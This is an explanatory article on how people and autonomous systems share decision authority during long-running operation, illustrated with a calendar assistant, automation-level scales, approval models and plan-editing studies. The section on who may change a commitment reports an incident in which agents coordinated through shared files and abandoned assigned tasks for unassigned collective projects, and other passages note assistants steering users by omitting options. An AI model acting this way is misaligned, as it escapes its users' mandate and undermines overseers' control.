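# Shared decision authority between humans and autonomous systems in continuous operation

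## What it means to share decision authority

In shared decision authority, a person and an autonomous system each have the right to make some of the decisions in a common task, and authority over a decision can pass between them during the task. It matters most in continuous operation, where a system runs for long periods without reaching a natural end point at which a person reviews everything. The problem of how to share authority arises in some form with aircraft, vehicles, robots, medical devices and software agents.

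One example is a software assistant that manages a person's calendar and messages, similar to one in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026). The assistant runs for months and can read its user's mail, book and move meetings, and write to other people in her name. Some of its decisions are routine, such as moving a weekly check-in with a colleague from Tuesday to Wednesday. Others need her consent, such as cancelling a meeting with an important client. Her priorities also change. In January she wants every free hour for a product launch, but in April her father is ill and she wants that time for him.

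### Authority, autonomy, control and responsibility

Decision authority is the recognised right to settle a decision, whoever carries it out. If the user picks the restaurant and the assistant books the table, the user has the authority. Autonomy is how far the system acts without human input, which may be more or less than its authority allows. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis et al., 2026), a study of software agents in supply chains, makes the same distinction. An assistant that has permission to move check-ins but asks every time has less autonomy than authority. If it declines a wedding invitation on its own, merely because it has access to the mailbox, its autonomy exceeds its authority. This can easily happen because a password gives access to far more than the user meant to delegate.

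Control is the power to influence how events turn out, and it requires someone to perceive the situation, choose a response and act on it. A user on a ten-hour flight without internet keeps her authority over the client meeting but has no control over it. Responsibility covers both the duty to see that a decision goes well and the need to answer for it afterwards. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues relate all these terms to ability and accountability in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*. Designers of human–machine systems have a rule of thumb that nobody should be responsible for more than they have authority over, or have authority over more than they are able to handle. Ability here includes time and information as well as skill, so it would be unfair to blame the user on the plane for a cancellation she could not have seen.

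The assistant's mandate is the set of decisions it may make without asking the user. Approval is the user's consent to a specific action before the assistant carries it out.

### Why instructions given in advance run out

The simplest way to run such an assistant would be an up-front command, an instruction that the user fixes before the work starts and leaves unchanged while it runs. She might tell it to keep Thursday evenings free, never move a client meeting, and accept anything from her manager. If her manager then proposes a Thursday dinner, two of these rules conflict, and she hasn't said which takes priority. Adding more rules helps only to a limited extent. Mirsky and colleagues observe that people usually make the outcome they want much more explicit than the division of authority in reaching it. Someone who asks an agent to gather information may expect to make the consequential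 choices herself without saying so.

A command that was complete when it was given can also become outdated as circumstances change. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes a case in which pilots have loaded the data for an automatic landing on one runway when the air traffic controller tells them that strong south winds require them to use another. The new approach runs over mountains and lacks the equipment for an automatic landing, so they disengage the autopilot and fly by hand. Over months, equipment wears out, the surroundings gradually change, obstacles appear that no designer prepared for, and the goals may change too.

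People also learn what they want by seeing the results of their instructions. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pack her meetings together and leave whole mornings clear. After an afternoon of six calls without a pause, she finds that she would rather have the gaps. Drafting the instruction more carefully would not have helped, because she formed the preference only after experiencing the result.

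### From ten levels to four functions

Early research on dividing work between people and machines looked for a fixed division. In 1951 Fitts published a list of what people do better (improvising, exercising judgment) and what machines do better (responding quickly, repeating a task), which a designer could use to assign each function permanently to one or the other. Inagaki recounts how a US Air Force project on cockpit automation revealed the limits of this approach in the 1970s. The investigators found situations in which the pilot and the computer chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action, and began to ask why a function should belong to only one of them.

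*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. This was an early application of supervisory control, in which a person instructs a computer from time to time and watches the results while the computer handles the moment-to-moment control. With an experimental arm at MIT in those years, an operator could record a routine for taking a nut off a bolt, start it, and take over again at any point by pulling on the control stick.

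Sheridan and Verplank's report also introduced a ten-level scale of automation. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they meant the scale to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and never intended it as guidance for designers. The table follows the simplified version that Inagaki reproduces and applies it to booking a single meeting.

| Level | What the computer does | The calendar assistant |
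|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The user finds a time herself |
| 2 | Offers all the options | Lists every free slot |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Lists three good slots |
| 4 | Suggests one | Recommends Tuesday at ten |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Sends the invitation once she agrees |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | Sends it in an hour unless she stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Sends it and tells her |
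| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Sends it and tells her if she inquires |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it selects to | Sends it and tells her only if its own rules call for that |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Runs the calendar without her |

Inagaki puts the limit of the human's final authority between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the system acts only after the user agrees, while at level 6 it acts unless she objects. The difference is small when she is at her desk, but when she is asleep she cannot object, so level 6 amounts to level 7.

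A single number for a system's level of automation still combines several kinds of work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting) so that a designer can automate each to a different degree. On an aircraft, for instance, the collision avoidance system chooses a manoeuvre and instructs the pilots to climb, but it cannot move the controls.

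The calendar assistant's level of automation differs across the four functions. It gathers information at close to the highest level, since it reads every message and calendar entry without asking. Its analysis rates nearly as high because it spots clashes, estimates travel times and guesses which senders matter, and the user seldom sees how. The levels for choice and action depend on the stakes. For the weekly check-in, the assistant picks the new slot, moves the meeting and reports afterwards, which is level 7 for both functions. For the client meeting, it should only suggest a cancellation (level 4) and carry it out once the user approves (level 5). A committee of the US National Research Council favoured a similar pattern for air traffic control, with heavy automation of gathering and analysis but most decisions left to human controllers.

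A system that rates high on gathering and analysis can shape people's decisions by controlling what they know. If an engine catches fire during take-off, the aircraft's systems may hold back the fire bell until the plane has climbed to about 400 feet, to spare the pilots an alarm at the worst moment. This filter is sensible, but it also limits what the pilots get to decide. An assistant that files a client's complaint among the newsletters limits its user's decisions in the same way, with less justification. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes human activity as well as replacing parts of it.

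Around 2000, researchers turned to adjustable autonomy, the design of systems whose independence can rise or fall during a run. One application was life support for space crews, who had to take some samples by hand because the sensors were not good enough, and who might want to step in when something new happened. Another was Electric Elves, a set of office assistants that rescheduled meetings for a research group. By 2004, long running times had become a subject in their own right, and the symposium *Interaction between Humans and Autonomous Systems over Extended Operation* examined how the human role changes with circumstances.

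### Who may change the level, when, and on what evidence

A rating describes one moment, so a system that runs for months also needs rules for moving from one rating to the next. Inagaki argues that designers must decide "who does what and when". In flying, for example, no permanent assignment of course and altitude control would be practical. Pilots usually control both during take-off. They may give altitude to the automation in the climb, hand over both in the cruise, and take one back for the descent.

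The power to make such a switch is distinct from the level itself. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* calls this power invocation authority, which can lie with the person, the computer, or both, through mutual suggestions and approvals. Sheridan (2011), in *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*, also treats the level and the authority to allocate as separate concepts. After fifty faultless reschedulings, for example, the calendar assistant might begin to move client meetings too. If it can do so without the user's agreement, the level she chose is only a starting value, whereas she still sets the level if the assistant can only propose the change.

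Inagaki sorts the triggers for transferring authority between a person and a system into three kinds: critical events, measurements of the person, and models of the person. Critical events are the easiest to build in. For example, an AI assistant may be allowed to rearrange a user's day without asking if an airline cancels the user's flight. But the event is weak evidence of the person's state, because the same event strains some people more than others. Measurement tracks the person directly, through heart rate, performance, or, in the assistant's case, a growing number of unanswered requests. It adapts to the individual, but not everyone welcomes the monitoring, and it detects overload only after it has begun. A model of the person could predict overload in advance, but it is unclear whether anyone can build one that is good enough.

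The experiments that Inagaki reviews give mixed evidence on whether the person or the computer should decide when automation takes over a task. Hancock, Arthur and Caird found in 1991 that people managed a resource task more efficiently when they decided for themselves when to hand a separate tracking task to the automation. Harris and co-workers later found that leaving the decision to the computer could work better when the workload jumped abruptly, and that tired participants were less likely to switch the automation on even when they were supposed to. People may therefore be good judges of when they need help, but less so when they are tired or their workload suddenly rises. These were laboratory studies of people handling several tasks at once, such as tracking and monitoring, so applying them to an assistant that runs for months is an extrapolation.

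Recent design work has moved towards mixed levels. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) built two interfaces for a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. In one, the system proposed tasks and the operator chose among them. In the other, the system acted on general goals and the operator could intervene afterwards. Two naval experts did not consistently prefer either one. The team then combined them, so that routine manoeuvres go ahead while sensitive actions wait in a "human-approved" mode. A planner can lock critical tasks to this mode for a whole mission. It seems right that authority to execute should vary with the sensitivity of the action, but the evidence here is thin because only two further experts assessed the combined version. The "human-approved" mode also lets an action proceed once a visible countdown expires, and by Inagaki's account the human then no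 longer has final authority. Van Tuijn and colleagues concede that switching between modes may leave operators unsure who is in control.

Other researchers doubt that levels are the right tool. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes John Lee's view that using several perspectives may work better than refining the single question of who does what, and Sheridan's own doubt that dividing functions between people and automation can be made a science. Trumpler and colleagues object that existing scales sort systems into a few classes by subjective judgment and cannot track a system over its life. They propose a continuous score for each task instead, and tested it in a simulated beer supply chain. Autonomy was only weakly linked to costs overall, but more of it helped the firms upstream and harmed those nearer the customer, which counts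 against looking for one right level even within a single system. Levels remain in use, partly because they give engineers, commanders and policy-makers a common vocabulary, and the European aviation regulator EASA has its own set.

### Five difficulties in current systems

The report by Mirsky and colleagues, from the research community that works on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems, lists five difficulties that today's assistants have not solved. It is a position piece that draws on existing studies, and its contributors have a stake in the claim that their field's older work holds many of the remedies. They also link recent security incidents to language-model researchers' failure to consult that work, but offer little argument for the link. The list of difficulties is better supported, and each one appears in the calendar example once the assistant has run for more than a few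 days.

An assistant that shares decision authority with a user needs to understand her intentions. If she declines three Friday calls in a row, for example, the assistant must work out whether this is a new rule or a busy month. A language model can produce a plausible account of her intentions without keeping that account consistent or revising it properly when new evidence arrives. Good scores on tests of reasoning about other minds are limited evidence of this ability, because the results still depend on how the tester frames the task.

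The assistant can act, seek approval, wait, interrupt, refuse or hand the matter over, and it has to allow for slow replies and actions already under way. Constant requests wear the user down, and passing her a decision achieves little if she lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. Commitments also outlast single actions. If the assistant has promised a colleague an answer by Friday and cannot get one, somebody has to be responsible for that promise, and connecting more agents and tools does not determine who.

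Different kinds of disagreement need different treatment. A dispute about when the client is free requires checking the facts, rival plans for the week require deliberation, and conflicting interests between the user and her colleagues may require negotiation. If the system recommends a single time, the user may not be able to tell whose priorities it favored. Explanations do not reliably help, because a fluent one may make people more willing to accept a recommendation even if it doesn't identify what produced that recommendation.

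Mirsky and colleagues treat strategic influence and deception as a further difficulty. A coworker may claim to be free only at four o'clock to get the slot he prefers. The assistant can also steer the user by showing some options and omitting others, even if everything it says is true. Its confident, friendly manner doesn't show that it is competent. The user needs calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches how reliable the system is at the task. Designing the system for maximum acceptance works against that calibration.

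The last difficulty is that the assistant and the user are both learning. When the user drags a meeting from eight o'clock to ten, she may be correcting that one entry, expressing a general dislike of early starts, or signalling that the assistant should leave her mornings alone. Each interpretation calls for a different change in what the assistant does. The user is also learning when to rely on the assistant and when to step in, and if her calendar runs well, she may not notice that she has become too dependent on the assistant.

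Three questions underlie all five. Authority concerns who may make a given decision and who may reopen it. Trust concerns how far the user should rely on the assistant, and what experience should change that. Accountability concerns who must answer for the result when, for example, the assistant cancels the wrong meeting and the client leaves. These questions are hard to answer separately. A user who cannot tell how reliable the assistant is has no sound basis for setting its mandate, and it is hard to hold her accountable for the cancellation if she never had a real chance to stop it.

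## How a decision is proposed, approved and reopened

Whether the user had a real chance to stop the cancellation depends on what happened between the assistant's suggestion and the message to the client. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) divides that interval into three stages. First, one party proposes an action. The other then evaluates it, given the autonomy level (the current division of control and authority) and the attention available for judging the proposal. Finally, the evaluation results in an action, possibly different from the one proposed, that one of them carries out.

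Planning software often represents a problem as a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state and the reward for every action in every state. A designer can include the user's approval in those probabilities, for instance by specifying that a request to cancel the client meeting succeeds 70% of the time. That number combines how often the user agrees with how often the cancellation goes through, so if she becomes stricter, the designer has to find and correct every number that her strictness affects. Shekhar and colleagues model the two separately, so the designer only has to change the acceptance rule. They concede that a carefully arranged ordinary model could express the same things, and they have not yet measured how much effort theirs saves.

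### Moves and outcomes

In the model, the AI can execute an action, advise one, request authorization for one, or stay passive. The person can execute an action herself, request advice, stay passive, or authorize. To authorize here means to take up the proposal and judge it, so it can end in a refusal. A pair of moves, one from each side, gets its meaning from the context through an interpretation function:

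*I*((*a*, *h*), (*l*, *t*)) = σ

The AI's move is *a*, the person's move is *h*, the autonomy level is *l* and the person's attention is *t*. The result, σ, is how the proposal will be resolved. Pairs that make no sense in the context get ⊥ instead, and the planner leaves them out.

Shekhar and colleagues describe five values of σ. In teleoperation the person carries out the action, and in full autonomy the AI does. With advice, the person accepts the AI's suggestion with probability ρ and carries it out herself, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Authorization uses the same acceptance rule, but the AI carries out what she accepts, and if she refuses, control passes to her. In recovery, the exchange has broken down, perhaps because nobody is paying attention, and a prepared fallback takes over.

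The function does not depend on the state of the task. A request to cancel the client meeting is a request for authorization whether the client is still at home or already on the train. Afterwards, the state affects both the user's willingness to accept and the consequences.

A worked example shows when advising beats acting alone. A robot and a person must choose one of three bridges. The safe bridge pays each of them 15 at once, with an 80% chance of 10 more later. The second costs the person 15 and the robot 40 to cross, but has a 99% chance of paying 150 later. The third pays the robot 20, costs the person 15, and has a 90% chance of paying 112. The person is short-sighted and counts later rewards at a fifth of their value, whereas the robot counts them at 99%. Left to herself, the person takes the safe bridge, which is worth 15 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 = 16.6 to her. The robot alone takes the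 third, worth 20 + 0.99 × 0.9 × 112, or about 120. If the robot recommends the second bridge and the person agrees, the crossing is worth −15 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 150, or about 132. If she refuses, she falls back on 16.6. The value of giving advice is therefore

132ρ + 16.6(1 − ρ),

which exceeds 120 once ρ is above about 0.90. At an acceptance rate of 0.95 the advice is worth about 126, and at 0.2 only about 40.

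The threshold of 0.90 depends heavily on whose rewards count, because the figure of 120 includes the robot's preference for the third bridge. If both bridges are valued using the person's rewards and the robot's foresight, the third bridge is worth about 85 and the safe one about 23. Advice is then the better choice if she accepts it more than about 57% of the time.

A person's attention can also change what the system should suggest. In tests with no human participants, which used a simulated grid with three bridges, the best advice just above the second bridge was to turn left when the modelled person's attention was medium or lower. When attention was high, the best advice was to go down and cross, because the modelled person had a 0.82 chance of accepting it, compared with 0.47 at the lowest attention level.

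### Attentive, busy and silent users

Suppose that at four o'clock on Wednesday the calendar assistant finds that Thursday's client meeting clashes with a hospital appointment for the user's father. It asks for approval to move the meeting to Friday at ten, a slot the client is holding until six.

If the user is at her desk, she opens the request, remembers that the client's finance director never works on Fridays, and refuses. Control passes to her, and she writes to the client herself. If she is between two calls, she sees only the headline. In Shekhar and colleagues' model, the person mostly accepts good advice less often when attention is low, but a real user in a hurry might equally tap yes without reading, and then the meeting moves to a day that doesn't work. If she is on a plane, nobody evaluates the proposal, and a default that somebody chose earlier determines what happens at six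 o'clock.

The model leaves the content of that default to the designer. There are several candidates, and they go wrong in different ways.

| Default if she has not answered by six | Result | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | The meeting moves to Friday | She would have refused, and the client has already rearranged the day |
| Drop the proposal | The meeting stays on Thursday | The clash remains, and she finds out too late to fix it politely |
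| Keep waiting | The request stays open | She approves a slot that the client has since given away |
| Ask a colleague | The colleague decides | The colleague lacks her reasons, and learns about her father's illness |
| Take a holding step | The assistant asks the client to keep the slot until morning | The client may say no, and the message itself needs permission |

If the person asked does not reply, going ahead with the proposal is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. This treats silence as consent, which is easy to exploit because a request sent at three in the morning will almost certainly go unanswered. Dropping the proposal leaves her with a scheduling clash she would probably have wanted to resolve, even though it looks cautious. A temporary hold, where one is possible, is usually the better choice because it keeps both days available.

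A sensible rule is to choose the default based on what she could still undo in the morning. The assistant might go ahead with the weekly check-in after an hour without a reply, but never go ahead with the client meeting without her approval. It should also record whether she opened the request. If she read it and didn't reply, she may be hesitating, but if she never opened it, the assistant can't infer anything about her wishes. How long to wait and when to ask are separate problems.

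### What partners owe each other after agreeing

Shekhar and colleagues' model ends when the action is executed. It also has no counterproposals, because a refusal hands control to the person, and they leave longer exchanges to future work. But in a system that runs for months, approved decisions repeatedly need to be reconsidered, as when the client asks for another day or the hospital moves the appointment. In the 1980s and 1990s, philosophers and computer scientists developed accounts of joint action that help explain when a partner may reopen a settled matter and what that partner then owes the other.

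The philosopher Michael Bratman starts from the fact that people have too little time to reconsider everything continually, so an intention settles a question until they have some reason to reopen it. Bratman's *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992) extends this account to people acting together. Each participant responds to what the other intends and does, is committed to the joint activity, and is prepared to support the other's part in it. Each also intends that they act through plans that mesh. Two people's plans to paint a house together do not mesh if one insists on red all over and the other on blue. Their plans can mesh without being identical. If one cares only that the paint is red and the other only that it is cheap, a cheap red paint satisfies both. Coercion and deception are incompatible with this kind of cooperation, so an assistant that gets its Friday slot by hiding the other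 options has not cooperated with its user, even if she approves the choice.

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave a more formal account in *Teamwork* (1991). Drivers in a convoy act together, they observed, while drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate without doing so. If the convoy's leader silently decides to go elsewhere, a driver who doesn't know the way is stranded. Their central notion is the joint persistent goal. Partners have such a goal, *p*, if they mutually believe that *p* is not yet achieved, mutually know that they all want it, and each keep *p* as a "weak goal" until they mutually believe that it is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant. Someone with a weak goal is either still pursuing *p*, or has privately concluded that it is finished or futile and now aims to tell the others. A partner who reaches that conclusion can therefore stop working towards *p* at once, but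 still has to tell the others.

If the client writes that the project is cancelled, the assistant can stop looking for a meeting time, but it has to tell the user, and a note in a folder she never opens isn't enough. The user likewise has to tell the assistant if she decides the meeting isn't worth having, or it will go on negotiating in her name.

In *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action* (1996), Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus developed the theory of SharedPlans, which covers partners who begin before their plan is complete. The group needs mutual beliefs about a recipe, meaning a set of steps for the task, but can fill in the recipe as the work proceeds. Whoever takes on a step has a detailed plan for it, and the others need to believe that this plan exists but don't need to know its contents. Grosz and Kraus also distinguished intending to do something from intending that something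 happen. A partner who intends that a meeting take place should avoid actions that would prevent it, and should consider helping if another partner's step fails. Reopening a decision is ordinary on this account. If a client refuses the proposed day, the step of finding a time becomes incomplete again, while the rest of the plan stands.

Milind Tambe drew on both theories in the late 1990s to build teams of simulated helicopter pilots. In an earlier version without an explicit model of teamwork, a scout crashed and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. A duty to inform teammates doesn't help when an agent can no longer communicate, so Tambe's later agents also monitored whether teammates could still fill their roles and reassigned a role when they could not. A designer can build these duties into software without settling whether it has intentions in Bratman's sense.

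### Editing a plan before and during the work

Recent software agents often write their plans where the user can change them. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a document editor for researchers in which an agent proposes a list of steps, such as finding papers and summarising their methods. The researcher can edit, add or delete steps, take over a step herself, and correct the results. If she changes a finished step and runs it again, the agent redoes the steps after it.

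In a study of Cocoa, 16 researchers in computer science and related fields each worked on two open tasks from their own projects, one in Cocoa and one with a chat interface to the same agent. The median rating for how easily they could steer the system was 4 out of 5 for Cocoa and 3 for chat, and nobody rated Cocoa lower. Ease of use did not differ significantly between the two. Participants spent 34% of the session reading output in Cocoa and 54% with chat. They spent 15% of the session correcting output or doing steps themselves in Cocoa, and 3% correcting output with chat. They edited 28 of the 86 steps in Cocoa. People evidently use the chance to intervene when a system offers it, but the participants did not find Cocoa's results significantly more useful. The study compared Cocoa with chat, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from changing the plan during the work and how much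 from having an editable plan at all.

Microsoft's Magentic-UI, which browses the web and writes code, needs the user to accept a plan before it starts work. A lead agent then checks progress at every round, and if the plan no longer fits, it drafts another and asks the user to approve it. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) first tested the system with a language model playing the user on 162 question-answering tasks. Completion rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, although the agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks. This shows how much a little outside knowledge can add, but it exaggerates what an ordinary user would contribute, because the simulated user had a human-written solution plan for each task and supplied the final answer itself in 18% of them.

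Mozannar and colleagues then watched 12 people use the system. Many edited the plan before it ran, usually to add personal preferences. Changes during the run worked only some of the time, and one participant complained that the agent "had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Four wanted to alter a completed step and continue from there, which Cocoa allows. Four also wanted to be able to suggest a different action instead of only approving or refusing the agent's. Three found it excessive to request a change and then have to approve the revised plan. The request already expresses consent to that change, so a second approval is worth having only if the agent's revision goes beyond it.

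One way to prevent such surprises is to limit how much of the plan a revision can change. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, represent a plan as a graph of subtasks. When a user comments on the whole graph, the planner regenerates everything. The user can also comment on a selected part, in which case the planner receives only that part and its inputs and outputs, and the rest stays unchanged. This protects the work the user was happy with, though the planner could miss consequences elsewhere in the plan. Spreadsheet users in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) also felt more in control when they could correct single steps, and they wrote shorter instructions than when they had to prompt the agent again.

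Local correction requires the user to find the step that went wrong, which is slow in a long record. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, found that people located key elements 38% faster with a visual interface for such records. Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PLOVER*, tested how well correction works once somebody has found the fault. Their system operates ordinary programs through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. When a run goes off course, it revises only the pending steps and shows the revision as an explicit proposal. Working alone, the system failed 26 of 38 difficult tasks. With about two human interventions per task, it completed 17 of those 26 and partly completed another 6. Experts guided the repairs, so the study doesn't show whether an ordinary user would notice such failures in time.

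The best evidence on whether an agreed change appears in the finished work comes from programming. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, asked 16 developers to review one plan in the ordinary plan mode of a coding agent (Claude Code or Codex) and another in Waypoint, an interface that marks the agent's assumptions and decisions and lets the developer comment on each. Agents then implemented all 32 accepted plans without further human input, and the researchers checked whether the code met the developers' own requirements. It met 31 of 33 requirements from the Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 from the ordinary ones.

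That gap probably overstates the effect of the interface, since the two sets of commitments differed in kind. Six of the seven failures in the ordinary condition concerned tests, final checks or staged delivery. Review and revision averaged 18.0 minutes with Waypoint, compared with 8.2 in the ordinary condition, and the developers did no better with it on a short quiz about the code and the plan. All 32 implementations passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour, including one that stopped after the server work and omitted the planned web and mobile changes. That omission would have been easy to miss without the accepted plan for comparison. Felder and colleagues therefore regard an accepted plan as a record of what the developer authorised, and recommend that the plan show where the agent departed from it.

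### Actions already under way

An agent is often partway through a task when the plan changes. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), who examined 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, point out that a stop button doesn't settle whether the agent should abort at once, finish the current step, or roll back what it has done. They do not say which is best, and no single answer would suit every case.

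Suppose the assistant is moving a meeting of eight people from Thursday to Friday and has sent five of the new invitations when the user writes that Thursday is fine after all. Aborting leaves five people expecting Friday and three expecting Thursday, which is worse than either plan. Finishing the step gives everyone the same day, Friday, and the assistant can then move the whole meeting back. Rolling back means sending five corrections. If the step were a payment to the wrong supplier, aborting halfway would be the right choice.

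*Sagas* (Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, 1987) proposed dividing a long database transaction into steps and pairing each with a compensating step. If a step reserves a seat on a flight, its compensation cancels the reservation. The compensation cannot restore the old count of free seats, because other customers may have booked in the meantime. Similarly, the assistant cannot restore the calendar as it stood on Monday if colleagues have since filled the Thursday slot, and it cannot make anyone forget an email. Undoing an action is a new action with its own effects, so a correction sent to an important client may need the user's approval just as much as the original message did.

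Rerunning a step in Cocoa is easy largely because a literature search changes nothing in the outside world. Plover does not change completed steps, so correcting a wrong entry in a form the agent has already filled in takes a new step. Magentic-UI tries to catch irreversible actions before they happen. Its developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval, scrolling never does, and a second language model judges uncertain cases, such as clicking a button.

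Approvals can also depend on one another. If a user agreed to a Friday train ticket because her meeting was on Friday, her consent to the ticket should lapse when the meeting moves. Mirsky and colleagues recommend that an agent system record responsibilities and outstanding commitments alongside progress, so that the parties coordinate again after a failure instead of the system just calling the language model again. Such a record could also show which approvals a change has undermined.

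### Disagreements about facts, plans and interests

Some reopened decisions turn into disputes. Mirsky and colleagues criticise the common practice of having AI agents debate for a fixed number of rounds, then taking a vote or asking another model to judge. This procedure gives no reason for stopping after that number of rounds, and the verdict may not show which evidence supports it. They prefer dialogue protocols from argumentation research, which specify what participants may say, what each statement commits them to, and when the dialogue ends. The right protocol depends on whether the dispute is about facts, plans or interests, and each kind ends differently.

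An inquiry into a fact ends once the evidence has been gathered. When the assistant and the user deliberate over rival plans, they compare the options against aims they share. The user may object that back-to-back calls exhaust her, and the assistant may withdraw its proposal or show that the alternative would take up a free evening. The deliberation ends with a plan both can accept or a decision by whoever has the authority. When interests conflict, as when a colleague wants the four o'clock slot to leave early and the user wants it to visit her father first, no further fact will show that one of them is mistaken. They can trade, with the colleague getting the slot this week and the user next week.

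Settling a question of fact by compromise can produce absurd results. If one calendar lists a conference on the 12th and another lists it on the 14th, agreeing on the 13th sends everyone on the wrong day. Treating a clash of interests as a calculation is the opposite mistake, and it is harder to notice.

People can also gain in a negotiation by misstating what they need. Designers can sometimes write rules that make honesty each participant's best policy, but only under assumptions about what people want and know. Language models could help by extracting the arguments from a long email thread so that a formal program can work out which claims survive the objections. The answer depends on an accurate extraction, so the user should be able to correct a premise and see whether the conclusion changes. Many disputes mix all three kinds of disagreement, and it makes sense to check the facts first,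 since there is no point in bargaining over an hour when the client is away. In an emergency there may be no time for any of this, so the parties need a rule for who prevails.

### Who may change a commitment

An assistant that can propose, revise and negotiate could also make promises on its user's behalf, or release other people from theirs. Sunehag (2026) argues in *From Grind to Grasp* that authority over agreements, commitments and project priorities should stay with the human user. Agents could still do extensive work and direct other agents within an approved mandate, but would refer any commitment outside that mandate to the user.

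Sunehag's argument is mainly about groups of agents. Keeping a group working together is a task in its own right, and Sunehag expects that work to create shared commitments that no user assigned, including a commitment to maintaining the group. The evidence is an incident that OpenAI and outside investigators described in August 2026. Agents in hundreds of separate training and evaluation runs used shared files as message boards, and some left their assigned tasks to join collective projects they found there. Sunehag also worries that requests passed between household robots and other devices could gradually redirect them all towards purposes nobody authorised.

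Sunehag also argues that central direction can save work. In one small example, two components each hold one bit and must report whether the bits differ. Without fixed roles, both send and both report, which takes 18 operations. With a permanent sender and a permanent reporter it takes 13, and a single process that sees both bits needs only 5. But Sunehag accepts that a fair comparison must also count the work of supervising and checking, and in the calendar case the user's attention is the scarcest resource. Counting operations also cannot establish who should hold authority, because that depends on how likely agents are to drift from their users' purposes. One serious incident is a reason for caution, but it is a poor measure of the risk in ordinary use.

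*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 106 papers, favours more negotiation. It concludes that designers should treat an agent's autonomy as "a dynamic, negotiated property" that shifts with the phase of the task and its risk. One study it cites found that agents should lead while introducing goals and people should lead during revision. The review also recommends that agent and user share the work of repairing misunderstandings. It supports renegotiating who does what more than it supports letting agents rewrite promises, and it insists that users must be able to override the agent at any point.

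The practical case for letting agents renegotiate commitments is stronger. The assistant is often the first to learn that a promise cannot be kept. If it has told a colleague to expect an answer by Friday and the user is on a flight until Saturday, a ban on reopening commitments leaves the colleague waiting for an answer that will not arrive on time. A routine meeting that two people's assistants could arrange in a second may take days if both must check every possible time with their users.

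Much of this conflict disappears if the right to propose a change is separate from the right to make it. On Cohen and Levesque's account, the assistant should always report that a commitment is in trouble, and Sunehag's argument does not forbid it to suggest a remedy. The user can also give the assistant a mandate to make some changes itself, such as delaying an internal deadline by a day if the colleague agrees, while keeping decisions about the client meeting for herself. The remaining danger is that small changes add up. Ten one-day delays would make a Friday report more than a week late, even though each delay was within the mandate. Such a limit therefore has to apply to the total change since the user last approved the commitment.

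## When control should pass between person and system

Many decisions fall near the edge of a system's mandate, so the system must decide during the task whether to act or leave them to the person. The simplest rule compares the expected value of acting with that of leaving the decision to the person. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) illustrates this rule with LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's incoming email and could open her calendar or draft an appointment.

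### A threshold for acting

LookOut should step in only if the user wants to schedule something, and it has to guess whether she does. Its classifier, trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar, estimated the probability *p* from the text of the message. Four outcomes are possible, because the program either acts or leaves the matter alone, and the user either wants help or doesn't. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, so the expected utilities are:

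EU(act) = *p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted)

EU(leave) = *p* × *u*(leave, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(leave, unwanted)

Let *B* be the benefit of acting when she wants help, *u*(act, wanted) − *u*(leave, wanted). Let *C* be the cost of acting when she doesn't, *u*(leave, unwanted) − *u*(act, unwanted). Acting is the better choice when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

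Suppose an email mentions lunch next week. Opening the calendar has a utility of 1 if the user wants it open and 0.6 if she doesn't, while leaving it closed has a utility of 0.4 if she wants it open and 1 if she doesn't. Then *B* is 0.6 and *C* is 0.4, so the program should act when *p* is above 0.4. An unwanted window is more annoying if she is absorbed in other work. If that lowers its utility from 0.6 to 0.1, *C* rises to 0.9 and the threshold to 0.6. A program can reduce *C* by attempting less. When LookOut could not determine which day a message referred to, it displayed the whole week instead of guessing.

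Horvitz adds the option of asking the user first. A question usually annoys her less than an unwanted action, but it is worth less to her than a wanted action taken without asking. If a question about the lunch is worth 0.9 when she wants help and 0.85 when she doesn't, the same method gives two thresholds. The program should do nothing when *p* is below about 0.23, ask between 0.23 and 0.71, and act above that. LookOut's users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

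The rule has no term for the time a person takes to answer. This mattered little in LookOut, because if the user ignored its question, it withdrew after a while and the only loss was that the calendar stayed closed. An unanswered question does much more harm when other people are waiting for the decision.

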